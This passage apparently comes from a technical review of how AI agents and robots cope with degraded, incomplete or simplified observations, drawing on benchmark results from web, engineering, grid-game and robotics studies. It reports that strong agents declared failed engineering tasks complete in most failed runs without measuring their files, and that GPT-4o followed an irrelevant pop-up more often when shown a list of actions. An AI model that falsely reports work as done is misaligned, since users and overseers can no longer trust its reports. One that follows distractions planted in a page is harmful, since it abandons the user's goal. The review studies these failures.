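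The accessibility tree is much shorter than the HTML. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), one field for entering a weight takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. However, the tree is incomplete on the many sites whose developers didn't follow accessibility guidelines. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can select a button further down the page, while the HTML or the tree may already list that button.

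*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compared these page formats on 330 office tasks, such as filling in forms and sorting lists. A page was about 57,000 tokens (word fragments) as HTML and 6,700 as a tree. The models date from 2024 to early 2026. The figures are success rates.

| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
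| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 45.0% | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | – |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | – |

With the tree, GPT-5.1 at high effort performed 76% as well as it did with HTML. Most of its gain from HTML came from filtering and sorting lists. The HTML in this test included layout information, such as which element lies on top of another, and the stronger models made fewer clicks that were blocked by an overlapping element. Enomoto and colleagues think the layout information explains part of the gain, but they didn't remove it to test this.

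The weaker models did worse with HTML although it contains nearly everything in the tree, so their loss is avoidable in principle. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b, for instance, tried to click on nonexistent elements much more often. Formatting explains a little of the difference, since the HTML used tags and the tree used indentation. When Enomoto and colleagues put the tree in tags too, GPT-5.1's gap shrank from 17.5 points to 13.3.

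Listing the available actions can stop an agent from choosing unavailable ones but make it more likely to follow a distraction. In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed agents a web shop with a pop-up box unrelated to the user's goal. Given only the screenshot, GPT-4o dismissed the box 87% of the time, followed it 7% of the time, and otherwise chose an unavailable action. When the input also listed the available actions in text, GPT-4o almost never chose an unavailable action, but it followed the pop-up 26% of the time. GPT-4V also followed the pop-up more often with the list, but its dismissal rate rose too, from 67% to 83%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

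### Resolution and history in newer models

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests mid-2026 models on a benchmark of 1,301 tasks in 26 engineering programs. The agents design machine parts, circuit boards and buildings, and software then checks the finished files.

Gao and colleagues scaled 1920 × 1080 screenshots down to 60% and 20% of their width and height. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 all scored highest at full resolution. Fine detail matters for tasks such as telling apart the small metal pads on a circuit board. At 60%, GPT-5.6 Sol kept most of its score and cost about 30% less to run, while Kimi K3 lost much more. A resolution that is adequate for one model can therefore be too low for another.

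Adding an accessibility tree to the screenshot helped Kimi K3, made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol and lowered the score of Gemini 3.7 Flash. All three needed fewer steps, but the cost rose by between 51% and 148%. The tree helps an agent find a button but doesn't identify which face of the part to cut.

The length of the record of earlier steps also affected models differently. Gao and colleagues kept the last 5, 10 or 15 steps. Gemini 3.7 Flash improved with each increase, GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed beyond 10, and Kimi K3 did best at 10. On 11 tasks, Kimi K3's score fell to zero when the record grew from 10 steps to 15.

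On the shorter office tasks, a longer record helped more consistently. Enomoto and colleagues compared agents that saw no earlier pages with agents that saw the last four. All nine model settings did better with the earlier pages, by between 0.3 and 10.9 points. The smallest gains could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all nine settings improved. Agents with a record were also less likely to repeat the action they had just taken. For most models, recording only the changes between pages worked about as well as keeping nine full pages, with about a third of the input.

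Agents can also degrade their own observations when they move work from one program to another. In one EngiWorld run, importing a drawing lost the model's scale. In another, a table of circuit-board measurements had the wrong column name, so the next program couldn't use it. Four tasks came in two versions, one with a fixed sequence of programs and one that let the agent choose its method. All 28 runs with the fixed sequence failed, while 13 of the 28 runs with a free choice of method succeeded. The comparison overstates the harm from these transfers, because the checks on the free-choice version covered only the final design.

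The strongest agents seldom noticed such errors. GPT-5.6 Sol ended 87% of its failed runs by declaring the task complete, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 74%. Looking at a picture of the design is a weak check because it can't confirm that a hole has exactly the right depth. To confirm that, an agent needs to measure the file, which these agents could have done but didn't.

### A small, noisy view of a grid

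Office and engineering tasks make it hard to vary how much of the environment an agent sees. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a grid game that gives the experimenter more control. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door within a limited number of moves. It sees only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it and may misread up to 20% of them. It can use energy to see further or to reveal hidden squares. Moves sometimes fail, hazards spread, and the rules change partway through.

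The models date from 2025. Each played 50 games on each size of grid.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The agent can see up to 25 of the 36 squares on the small grid but at most a quarter of the large one. The large grid also has longer routes and exposes the agent more to the other hazards, so the decline can't be attributed only to seeing a smaller share of the grid.

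The best model changes with the size of the grid, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka take as a sign that different strategies suit different kinds of uncertainty. The models did use different strategies. GPT-5 mini, for example, paid for extra information early and used the fewest moves in the games it won. But with 50 games, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Only Qwen3's failure stands out clearly, and chance could easily produce most of the changes in ranking among the top four.

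They also varied one difficulty at a time, with all the others switched off. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do better with a moderate amount of noise than with none. But each point on those curves is based on five games, and an agent that wins 60% of the time will win two or fewer out of five about a third of the time. That is too few games to show whether noise helped.

### Where a run is lost

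A long run can fail well before anything visibly goes wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, an October 2026 study, measured when this happens in agents that fix bugs in software. They rebuilt the state of the computer at points along a failed run, restarted the agent from each point many times, and counted how often it succeeded. If V(t) is the probability of success after step t, then the loss at step t is

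V(t − 1) − V(t)

V ends at zero in a failed run, so the losses over the run add up to the agent's success rate on that task at the start. The *decisive step* is the one with the largest loss. Measuring one run took 331 restarts on average.

The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B. Shen and colleagues studied 47 failed runs on tasks that it sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. The decisive step typically came 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first change to the code. In one case, the agent ran a file search at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before that step and in none of 32 from after it.

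Reading accounted for 81% of the decisive steps but also for 75% of all steps, so a reading step was only slightly more likely to be decisive than the average step. This is weak evidence that reading is where agents go wrong. The idea of a single decisive step is also doubtful. In 30 of the 47 runs, the probability of success fell gradually over many steps, and in simulations the full procedure picked the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. The finding that the decisive step comes early is better supported, because a second, weaker agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, had its decisive step 27% of the way through a typical run.

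Shen and colleagues also gave the transcripts to four language models and asked each to mark the first mistake. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step, and at about two-thirds of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at all. GPT-6.1 Sol found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, compared with 1 of 10 for a human reader. If a test requires every step to be valid, as AgentNoiseBench does, a judge like GPT-6.1 Sol could fail most of the successful runs.

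The agents in this study received the true contents of the files they opened, and Shen and colleagues suspect that the damage often came from how an agent interpreted them. When the researchers restarted 30 of the failed runs from the beginning, with only the steps that remained, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on.

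## Cases where less detail does no harm or helps

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave a language model a mechanical puzzle to solve with a robot arm. The model needed fewer moves when it worked from camera images than when it received the true state of the puzzle. In a simulated version, another model's success rate nearly tripled when it received false reports about the results of its moves.

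### The lockbox

The puzzle is a *lockbox*, a set of parts that block one another. This one has two sliding bars and two rotating handles on a wooden panel. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on where the others are. OpenAI's o1 has to move one particular handle within 20 moves, without being told which parts block which. It picks a part, the arm tries to move it, and o1 receives a new observation.

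o1 attempted the puzzle ten times with each of three kinds of input: a colour image, a colour image with depth, and a text listing the true position of every part. It succeeded eight times with each. All eight successes came within 11 moves with colour images and within 15 with the text, while results for images with depth mostly fell in between. A simple program modelled on how people solve such puzzles succeeded every time when given the true positions, and it had solved 80% of its attempts by move 9. The text therefore contained enough information to solve the puzzle quickly.

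o1 often misjudged what its last move had changed. It did so on 21.7% of moves with colour images, 26.8% with depth added, and 4.9% with the text, which stated the answer outright. Zenkri and Brock suspected that the errors were helping, and tested this in a simulation with text only. After each move, the simulation reversed the reported outcome with a fixed probability, so a blocked bar might appear to have moved. The puzzle itself didn't change.

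GPT-4o solved the simulated puzzle in 7 of 30 attempts (23.3%) when the reports were accurate. Its success rate peaked at 20 of 30, about 2.85 times as high, when 40% of the reports were false, and declined as the share of false reports rose further.

Zenkri and Brock think the false reports broke up loops. When a part doesn't move, an accurate report describes the same state again, and the model tends to repeat its choices. A false report gives it something new to respond to. They counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more moves occurred at least twice in one attempt. About 80% of attempts contained a loop when all reports were accurate, and the share was roughly a quarter lower at the 40% flip rate.

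### How far to trust the result

The robot experiment is weak evidence that images are better than the true state. Eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 49% to 94%. The difference between 11 and 15 moves depends on when the eighth success came in each group. The images may also show how the parts block one another, which the text leaves out, so they may not simply be a poorer version of it. If misreadings helped, o1 should have done better with images that included depth than with plain ones, since it misread the images with depth more often.

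The simulation is more convincing. A gap as wide as 7 versus 20 successes in 30 attempts would rarely arise by chance, even after accounting for 40% being the best of six noise levels. The explanation is less certain. Looping was negatively correlated with success (−0.69), but early success also leaves less time for a loop to form. Science of Intelligence's *Robotics and AI Will Never Feel the Same Again* reports that language models repeated actions and ignored feedback on a lockbox, but Brock is the institute's spokesperson, so this isn't independent evidence.

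The simulation also used a different model from the robot experiment, so it can't directly explain the robot's results. Both models came from the same developer in 2024, and Zenkri and Brock acknowledge that newer models may behave differently.

A better test would use one current model throughout and many lockboxes with different blocking patterns. It would need about 140 independent attempts per condition to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 65% one. It should include a player that picks parts at random, because a report that is right only 60% of the time gives the model very little information, and GPT-4o may have improved mainly by choosing more randomly. Another condition should keep the reports accurate but have the software reject any move that would complete a loop. If this raised the success rate as much as the false reports did, and adding false reports then didn't raise it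 further, the loop explanation would be much stronger.

### Distraction and missing values

Extra detail can also do harm by drawing attention away from what matters, as when weaker language models did worse with a web page's full HTML than with a short outline. People can have the same problem. Sealy and Feigh (2021), in *Impact of Missing Information and Strategy on Decision Making Performance*, asked 30 people to act as a warship's air-defence coordinators. Under time pressure, and with some of the data missing, they had to choose which of two targets was the greater threat. The correct answer came from a formula:

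threat = 0.6·a₁ + 0.3·a₂ + 0.1·a₄·(0.3 + 0.7·a₃)

Here a₁ is 1 if the target is at low altitude, a₂ is 1 if it is fast, a₃ is 1 if it is far from the neutral air corridor, and a₄ is 1 if it is small. Each is 0 otherwise.

The most accurate tenth of participants were right 90–97% of the time. They often ignored the less important attributes and estimated missing values only for the important ones. The least accurate tenth were right 80–85% of the time and estimated almost every missing value. Sealy and Feigh conclude that simple strategies work better than trying to weigh everything, and that the best participants also adapted more to the difficulty of each choice.

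But a tenth of 30 people is only three, and the participants chose their own strategies, so those who skipped details may have been better at the task for other reasons. The formula also suits skipping details, because a difference in altitude is worth 0.6 and everything else together is worth at most 0.4. Someone with complete data could compare altitude, then speed, then size, then distance from the corridor, stop at the first difference, and always choose the same target as the full formula. This shortcut would be less accurate in a task where several small clues can outweigh a large one.

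Participants were fastest and most accurate when they knew the same attributes for both targets. Increasing the total amount of information raised accuracy on hard choices but lowered it on easy ones. One possible reason is that when people know a value for only one target, they may guess badly about the other.

For example, suppose two targets fly at the same altitude, A is large and B is small, and 80% of all targets are fast. An operator knows A's speed but not B's, and treats the missing speed as slow. If A is fast, the operator picks A and is right only if B is slow, which is 20% of the time. If A is slow, the operator picks B because of its size and is right. Overall, the operator is right 36% of the time. If A's speed is hidden too, the operator always picks B and is right 84% of the time. An operator who correctly assumed that B was probably fast would be right 84% of the time whether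 or not they knew A's speed.

Computer simulations support this account. In *Decision Making with Incomplete Information Dataset* (Feigh, Canellas and Chua, 2014), some reductions in total information made simple decision rules more accurate. Canellas (2017) simulated 18 variations of decision strategies in the dissertation *Decision making with incomplete information*. When a strategy estimated missing values accurately, its accuracy depended only on the total amount of information. When its estimates were poor, its accuracy depended on how the gaps were distributed between the options. But uneven gaps affected the dissertation's human participants even when their estimates were accurate.

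### Fewer states to learn and fewer accidents to fit

An agent that is still learning can also benefit from a coarse view because it has fewer cells to learn about. This is why Kandemir and Çelikok's bounds favour the coarser view in a short training run. As an invented example, suppose that merging 40 states into 10 cells adds a loss of 0.1 per episode, and that the total learning loss after K episodes is √(cells × K). The coarse view then has the lower total loss for the first 1,000 episodes, and the detailed view has the lower loss after that. A short training run can therefore give a misleading ranking of two sensors.

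Detail also gives a learning system more chances to find meaningless patterns. Suppose an agent learns from ten examples, each with a thousand irrelevant yes/no details that vary at random. The chance that at least one irrelevant detail matches the right action in all ten examples is 62%. With only 50 irrelevant details the chance is 5%, and with a thousand details but 20 examples it is 0.1%. Removing detail therefore helps most when training data is scarce. The robot arms that had learned where an object usually stands, instead of looking for it, relied on an accidental pattern of this kind.

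Psychologists have found that simple decision rules, which use little information, can perform robustly compared with more complex models (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010). Critics reply that these rules only look simple, because someone first has to work out which clue is most important. The same objection applies to machines, since an engineer who removes the right details from an observation has already done part of the agent's learning.

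Some evidence also comes from driving. In 2018, Matthias Müller and colleagues gave driving software a map of which pixels were road instead of the raw camera image. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) cites this as a case where abstraction helped software move from a simulator to the real world. The map left out the colours and textures that differed between the two.

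### Simplified training simulators

Simplifying the simulator a robot trains in doesn't reduce what the robot observes once deployed, so success after training in a crude simulator doesn't show that the robot can cope with a poor camera.

The best-known result comes from *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022). They trained policies to steer Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, around furniture to a given point. Each policy received depth images and the direction of the goal, and chose a speed and a turning rate. The detailed simulators calculated leg movements and contact forces 240 times a second. The simplified simulator moved the robot once a second to where the chosen speed and turning rate would take it.

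Truong and colleagues then tested the policies on a real Spot in an office lobby, with 15 runs for each kind of training.

| Training | Success in the lobby |
|---|---|
| Simplified physics, Habitat simulator | 100% |
| Detailed physics, iGibson simulator | 67% |
| Detailed physics, Habitat simulator | 40% |

The paper gives the middle figure as 67.7%, presumably a misprint for 66.7% (10 of 15 runs). The comparison within Habitat is fairer, because iGibson is also a much slower simulator. Even 15 successes out of 15 are consistent with a true success rate of about 80%. But in simulated tests with 1,100 episodes, policies trained on simplified physics also usually beat the others, even when the test used detailed physics.

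The simplified simulator's speed explains part of its advantage. In one comparison, it gave a policy ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. The policies trained on detailed physics also overfitted to the quirks of their simulator. For one smaller robot, success fell from 49.8% to 22.3% when Truong and colleagues moved such a policy to the other detailed simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) likewise warns that policies can score well in simulation by exploiting its errors.

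The simplification was harmless largely because Spot's own walking software controls its legs, so the policy didn't need to learn how they work. Truong and colleagues also put back one detail, the measured difference between the speed a policy commands and the speed Spot reaches. This raised the efficiency of Spot's routes from about 83 to between 88 and 89 out of 100. They don't recommend simplified physics for learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers.

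### What has followed

In October 2023, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme to test a broader version of this idea (*A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy*). It theorised that training on many varied, crude simulators would let robots adapt to a new environment within a day. The programme manager, Alvaro Velasquez, argued that an agent trained in a high-fidelity simulator "overfits to the dynamics of the simulation".

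*From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 teams and two planned competitions, one with four-legged robots in unfamiliar places and one with driverless racing cars. Its version of the theory also allows for some detailed simulation alongside the crude kind. DARPA has awarded grants, including $2.8 million for a project involving UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland. But DARPA's page for the programme, *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies*, still presents the theory as something to be tested and gives no competition results.

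Results from other groups suggest that a crude simulator is seldom enough alone. Deng and colleagues used one that treated a small two-legged robot as a moving point. Policies that went straight from this simulator to the real robot got through a maze only 27% of the time, because a steady robot and one about to fall over can have the same position and speed but need different actions. After Deng and colleagues used recordings of the real robot to correct the simulator and gave the policy a memory of earlier steps, success rose to 73% in the maze and from 7% to 56% in a ball-kicking task.

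In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) propose training Apollo, Apptronik's humanoid robot, in a simplified simulator and then an accurate one. Learning starts with random movements, which in an accurate simulation of a heavy robot soon demand more force than the motors can deliver. One policy therefore learns to walk in a simulator without friction, delays or limits on force, and a second policy learns to reproduce its movements in an accurate simulator. They say the result works on the real robot, but give no success rates and no comparison with training in the accurate simulator alone.

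For robot arms guided by cameras, realism generally helps. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that more realistic images consistently raised real-world success across five tasks, and that more realistic physics also helped, but less. *DISCOVERSE* (2025), which presents a simulator with realistic images, reports about 11% higher real-world success than with a rival simulator. Simplifying what another part of the robot already handles, such as Spot's legs, is safer than simplifying what the policy itself has to interpret.

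### Why Blackwell's theorem still holds

Blackwell's theorem, that garbling information never helps, applies only to agents that make the best use of their information, and GPT-4o didn't. An agent with accurate reports could reverse 40% of them at random and then play as GPT-4o did with noisy reports. It would succeed about 67% of the time, so the best policy for accurate reports must succeed at least that often. GPT-4o succeeded 23% of the time with accurate reports, so at least 43 percentage points of its shortfall were avoidable. The operator who treats a missing speed as slow makes a similar mistake, as does driving software that brakes worse after an upgrade to sharper images.

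The theorem doesn't account for the effort of thinking, so an agent with limited time may also do better to ignore some of its information. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* searched for the best strategies when using information takes effort. It found both a rule that relies on the most important clue and one that weighs everything, so how much to ignore depends on the situation. Limited training has a similar effect, since an agent with ten examples can't yet tell which of a thousand details matter. The Spot result doesn't conflict with the theorem, because every policy received the same kind of observations in the lobby.

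### When a curve stays flat or rises

A degradation curve that stays flat or rises needs an explanation before testers treat it as evidence of robustness. By the usual formula, GPT-4o retained 286% of its performance when 40% of its reports were false, mainly because it did so badly in the reference condition. Testers can check the likely explanations one at a time.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result if it is right |
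|---|---|---|
| The task doesn't need the information | Remove the information completely | The score stays the same |
| The rise is due to chance | Repeat the test with new scenes | The rise disappears |
| Errors break a bad habit | Keep the observations accurate and block the habit directly | The reference score rises |
| Extra detail distracts the agent | Remove only details that can't affect the right action | The score rises |
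| The agent hasn't learned to use the detail | Train it for longer or on more examples | Performance with full detail pulls ahead |
| The agent uses the remaining information well | Compare it with the best policy available | Their scores are close at every severity |

Only the last explanation means the agent is robust. If errors are breaking a bad habit, the tester should have the habit fixed and then measure the whole curve again. The repaired agent may start higher and fall as its observations get worse, which makes it look less robust even if it does better at every severity. Leaving the noise in place would be a poor remedy outside a puzzle, because a warehouse robot that escapes a loop by misreading 40% of its observations will also misread whether there is a person in the aisle.

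## Training and equipping an agent to cope with poorer observations

A team whose robot does badly in dust can retrain it, change how its software uses the images, or add a sensor. Teams usually try retraining first because it needs no new hardware. Retraining can reduce only avoidable loss, but for some faults most of the loss is avoidable.

### Training robot arms on bad images

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained π0, an earlier relative of the π0.5 model used in the robot-arm tests. At each step, their method distorts the camera image or rewords the instruction, then trains the model to produce the correct action for the clean input. This makes sense only if the distortion doesn't change the correct action and the model can still work out that action from the distorted input.

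The method also has to decide which distortion to practise next. It gives each one the score

r + α√(log n / k)

where r is how much the distortion has recently raised the model's training error, n is the number of training steps so far, and k is how often the method has already used that distortion. It picks the highest score, so it concentrates on whatever the model handles worst but returns now and then to distortions it has neglected. The method also adds small errors to the demonstrated movements, choosing the errors that the model fits worst.

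The table shows success rates on the LIBERO household tasks. The camera column is the average rate across six faults: random noise, dead pixels, blur, colour changes, rotation and shift.

| Version of π0 | Clean input | Six camera faults | All 17 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.0% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Trained on randomly chosen input faults | 94.8% | 69.9% | 61.8% |
| Trained on movement errors only | 96.0% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
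| Full RobustVLA | 95.5% | 90.0% | 76.6% |

Retraining with RobustVLA raised an agent's success rate from 20.8% to 93.8% when a tenth of the pixels were dead. The images were no better, so at least 73 percentage points of the original loss were avoidable. Success on clean images fell by half a point, and the retrained model runs about as fast as the original.

Training an agent on randomly chosen faults was no better overall than not training it on faults. It helped with dead pixels and noise, but the success rate fell from 93.1% to 80.8% when the scene contained irrelevant objects, and from 79.2% to 56.7% when the instructions were confusing.

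RobustVLA was trained on the same kinds of camera fault used to test it. Guo and colleagues cite pushes on the arm, where success rose from 37.1% to 40.8%, as evidence that it also copes with unfamiliar faults. The gain is small, and a push doesn't degrade the observation. The version trained only on movement errors is a better check because its training included no distorted images. It improved with dead pixels but got worse with rotated and shifted images, and its average success across the camera faults didn't improve.

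More demonstrations also help. On one task with a real robot arm, increasing the number of demonstrations from 25 to 100 raised the original model's success rate under faults from 37.5% to 65.0%. RobustVLA reached 92.5% on the same task with only 25 demonstrations.

### Changing the network instead of the training images

Because a team can't train an agent on every possible fault, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, used no corrupted training images and instead changed the adapter, a small module that passes image features to the language model inside the robot's controller. The features come in channels, each of which records one property across the whole image. The new adapter measures how strongly the channels vary together and weakens those that vary little with the rest, since random noise tends not to follow the shapes of objects. An ordinary adapter runs alongside it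 to preserve fine detail. The change adds fewer than 10 million parameters to a 500-million-parameter model, but it requires retraining the model.

These are average success rates over four groups of LIBERO tasks, with up to 19 kinds of image corruption.

| Severity of corruption | Ordinary adapter | StableVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 97% |
| 3 | 77% | 89% |
| 4 | 58% | 81% |
| 5 | 40% | 67% |

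Neither model had trained on altered images, apart from mild cropping and colour changes, so this is much better evidence about unfamiliar faults than RobustVLA's. The gain was small on CALVIN, a test with sequences of five tasks in an unfamiliar setting. At severity 5, the average number of completed tasks rose from 1.44 to 1.51.

Fu and colleagues also smeared oil on a real robot's camera lens and, separately, put a plastic cover over it. Averaged over four tasks, StableVLA's success rate fell by 10 percentage points with the oil and 12.5 with the cover, compared with 22.5 and 37.5 for the ordinary adapter. The larger π0.5 fell by 20 and 30 points, but its success rate on clean images was 82.5%, compared with 60% for StableVLA. Choosing between these two models by the size of the drop would therefore favor StableVLA, even though π0.5 still succeeded more often with the oil (62.5% against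 50%) and about as often with the cover (52.5% against 47.5%, with 40 trials each).

### Training tool-using agents with noise in small doses

Training on noise can also backfire for language-model agents, as Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Act under Noise*. Their method has an agent attempt each task 64 times and reinforces what it did in its more successful attempts. All the attempts are clean at first, but the method then makes some of them noisy. Tool calls fail, replies break off or contain wrong facts, and simulated users are vague, change their minds or ramble.

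The method increases the noise only when the agent has adapted to the current level. It tracks the gap

Δ = success rate in clean attempts − success rate in noisy attempts

on the same tasks. Once Δ falls below 5 percentage points, the noise becomes more frequent and more severe, and a larger share of attempts includes it, up to half. The method compares noisy attempts only with other noisy ones. Otherwise, training would discourage sensible behaviour that failed because the tools were broken.

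Chen and colleagues trained two small open models and tested them on AgentNoiseBench and on the clean versions of its tasks. After training with noise, the larger model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded in 32.1% of noisy attempts, averaged over six groups of tasks, compared with 27.5% after the same training without noise. On clean tasks, it succeeded in 37.7% of attempts after training with noise and 35.9% after training without it. The share of its clean performance that it kept under noise therefore rose from 76% to 85%, though it still failed most of the tasks.

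They also tried variants of the method on food-delivery tasks, using the smaller Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Success, noisy | Success, clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Without noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

An agent trained with noise in every attempt did little better than an untrained one, and even on noisy tasks it did worse than an agent trained without noise. Mixing in clean attempts accounted for most of the improvement. Raising the difficulty gradually added only 1.5 points, which could be chance, since each figure comes from 100 tasks with four attempts each.

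On noisy retail tasks, the agent trained with noise made fewer tool calls than the one trained without it (11.4 per task, compared with 13.7), but its replies were about twice as long. It wrote about 15% more text in total, including its reasoning. Training with noise also requires another language model to generate the noise.

The kinds of noise used in training closely match those in the test, and several researchers worked on both. The results therefore don't show how the agent would handle a different fault, such as a tool that returns yesterday's data.

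### Combining readings over time

An agent can also make better use of poor observations by remembering them and combining them into a belief, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes. Repeated readings of one object are easiest to combine using odds.

In the kerb example, the starting belief that the object is a person is again 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the detector is again right 80% of the time. The detector is four times as likely to report "person" when the object is a person as when it is a bin, so a "person" report multiplies the odds by 4, and a "bin" report divides them by 4. One report of each kind leaves the probability at 10%.

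Suppose, as before, that the car should slow down whenever the probability of a person is above 1%. After one "bin" report the probability is 2.7%, so the car should slow down. After two it is 0.7%, so the car can hold its speed.

That conclusion depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that half of the time the second report merely repeats the first, because the same shadow falls on both frames. The probability of two "bin" reports is then

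- 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12% if the object is a person;
- 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 72% if it is a bin.

Together, the two reports divide the odds that a person is there by only 6 instead of 16, which leaves a 1.8% chance. The car should slow down, but software that assumes independent errors will hold its speed. Reports that always repeat the first add no information, however many there are.

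Engineers can use recorded drives to estimate how often an error in one frame recurs in the next, and use those rates in the update. They can also space the readings further apart or take them from different angles. Waiting longer between readings has a drawback, because the car keeps moving and the person may move too. Repeated tool calls can also share an error. A language-model agent can get past a dropped connection by repeating a call, but if the database holds the wrong price, every call will return it.

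If an agent receives earlier readings but discards them, giving it memory can avoid the resulting loss. Memory takes little computing power compared with running the detector, so it is worth trying before a new sensor.

### Telling the agent what it can't see

Driving software has to detect when glare has made an image useless, so it seems natural to give a learning agent a signal of how reliable its perception is. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea in the CARLA simulator.

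In one study, each agent had to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind two cars that kept braking. It could only accelerate or brake, and it saw the road as a small overhead map. The researchers removed some of the surrounding cars from the map for stretches of 50 to 400 time steps. One agent trained with a correct map, another with cars missing, and a third with cars missing plus a signal identifying exactly which ones. Each then drove 60 times in each test condition.

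| Training | Finished, correct map | Finished, cars missing at times |
|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 85% | 0% |
| Cars missing, no signal | 70% | 58% |
| Cars missing, with signal | 60% | 33% |

The signal made the agent drive less cautiously. When cars were sometimes missing from its observations, it braked in 57% of time steps instead of 70% and kept an average of 29 metres from the car in front instead of 38. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that it adapts to the situation and generally completes its task faster while accounting for risks. But it finished far fewer drives than the agent without the signal and collected about 16% less of the reward it had been trained to maximise.

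An agent can always ignore such a signal, so the shortfall was avoidable and came from the training. The shortfall may have been due to one unlucky run, because the study appears to have trained only one agent of each kind. The signal was also better than any real one would be, because it was never wrong and it revealed that a hidden car existed.

Such signals may still be useful despite this result. In the cruise-control simulations, the controller that stayed stable had separate settings for working and failed detection, which the engineers had worked out in advance. A team that expects an agent to learn for itself how to use the signal should train several agents with it and several without it, and keep the signal only if it helps.

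### Looking closer where it could change the action

A self-driving car's camera often records more detail than its software has time to process. The software can instead concentrate on the parts of the image that could change what the car does. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compare this to a driver who checks the blind spot before changing lanes but not when driving straight on. Their method is called Decision-Guided Speculative Perception.

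1. The detector processes a copy of the frame that is only 320 pixels wide, and the planner chooses a provisional action from the result.
2. The software places a hypothetical object at each point of a grid on the road ahead and checks whether the planner's action would change. The points where it would change form the *decision-sensitivity field*.
3. The software picks out the *support*, which is the set of detections on which the current action rests, such as the truck that the car is braking for.
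4. The detector processes sharper crops of those regions only, and the new detections replace the old ones there.
5. The software works out the field and the support again from the updated scene, and repeats the process until there is nothing new to inspect. In the experiments it stops after three rounds at most.

For example, a car travelling at 10 metres a second has to brake at 10²/(2 × 50) = 1 m/s² to stop for a stationary obstacle 50 metres away. Suppose it brakes gently when the required braking reaches 1 m/s² and hard when it reaches 3.5 m/s². If the car is holding its speed, an unseen obstacle anywhere in its path within 50 metres would change its action, so the field is that stretch of road. If it is already braking gently, only an obstacle within about 14 metres would change its action. If it is braking hard, the field is empty, and the software only has to confirm that the obstacle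 is real. Limiting the field to places where an obstacle would change the car's action follows the same principle as splitting merged states only where they need different actions.

On three sets of recorded drives, the selective method chose the same action as a detector given the whole frame at 960 pixels in 97.5–98.7% of frames, using 22–27% of the pixels. Most frames are easy, though, and the 320-pixel version already agreed with that detector in 79–93% of all frames. In the frames where the 320-pixel version disagreed, the selective method corrected 87–92% of the actions. Much of that improvement came from better distance estimates, which corrected 60–70% even without sharper images. Processing the whole frame at 512 pixels with the same distance estimates corrected 80–84% and used more pixels than the selective method.

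Both kinds of region were necessary. Without the field, the share of corrected actions fell by 5 to 11 points, and without the support it fell to 39–44%.

Pham and colleagues prove that their method returns exactly the full-resolution action if four conditions hold:

- Objects that wouldn't change the action one at a time don't change it together.
- Removing detections outside the support leaves the action the same, even if one object from outside the field appears.
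- The detector finds exactly the same objects in a crop as it would find there in the whole frame.
- The crops cover every object in the field that the full-resolution detector would find.

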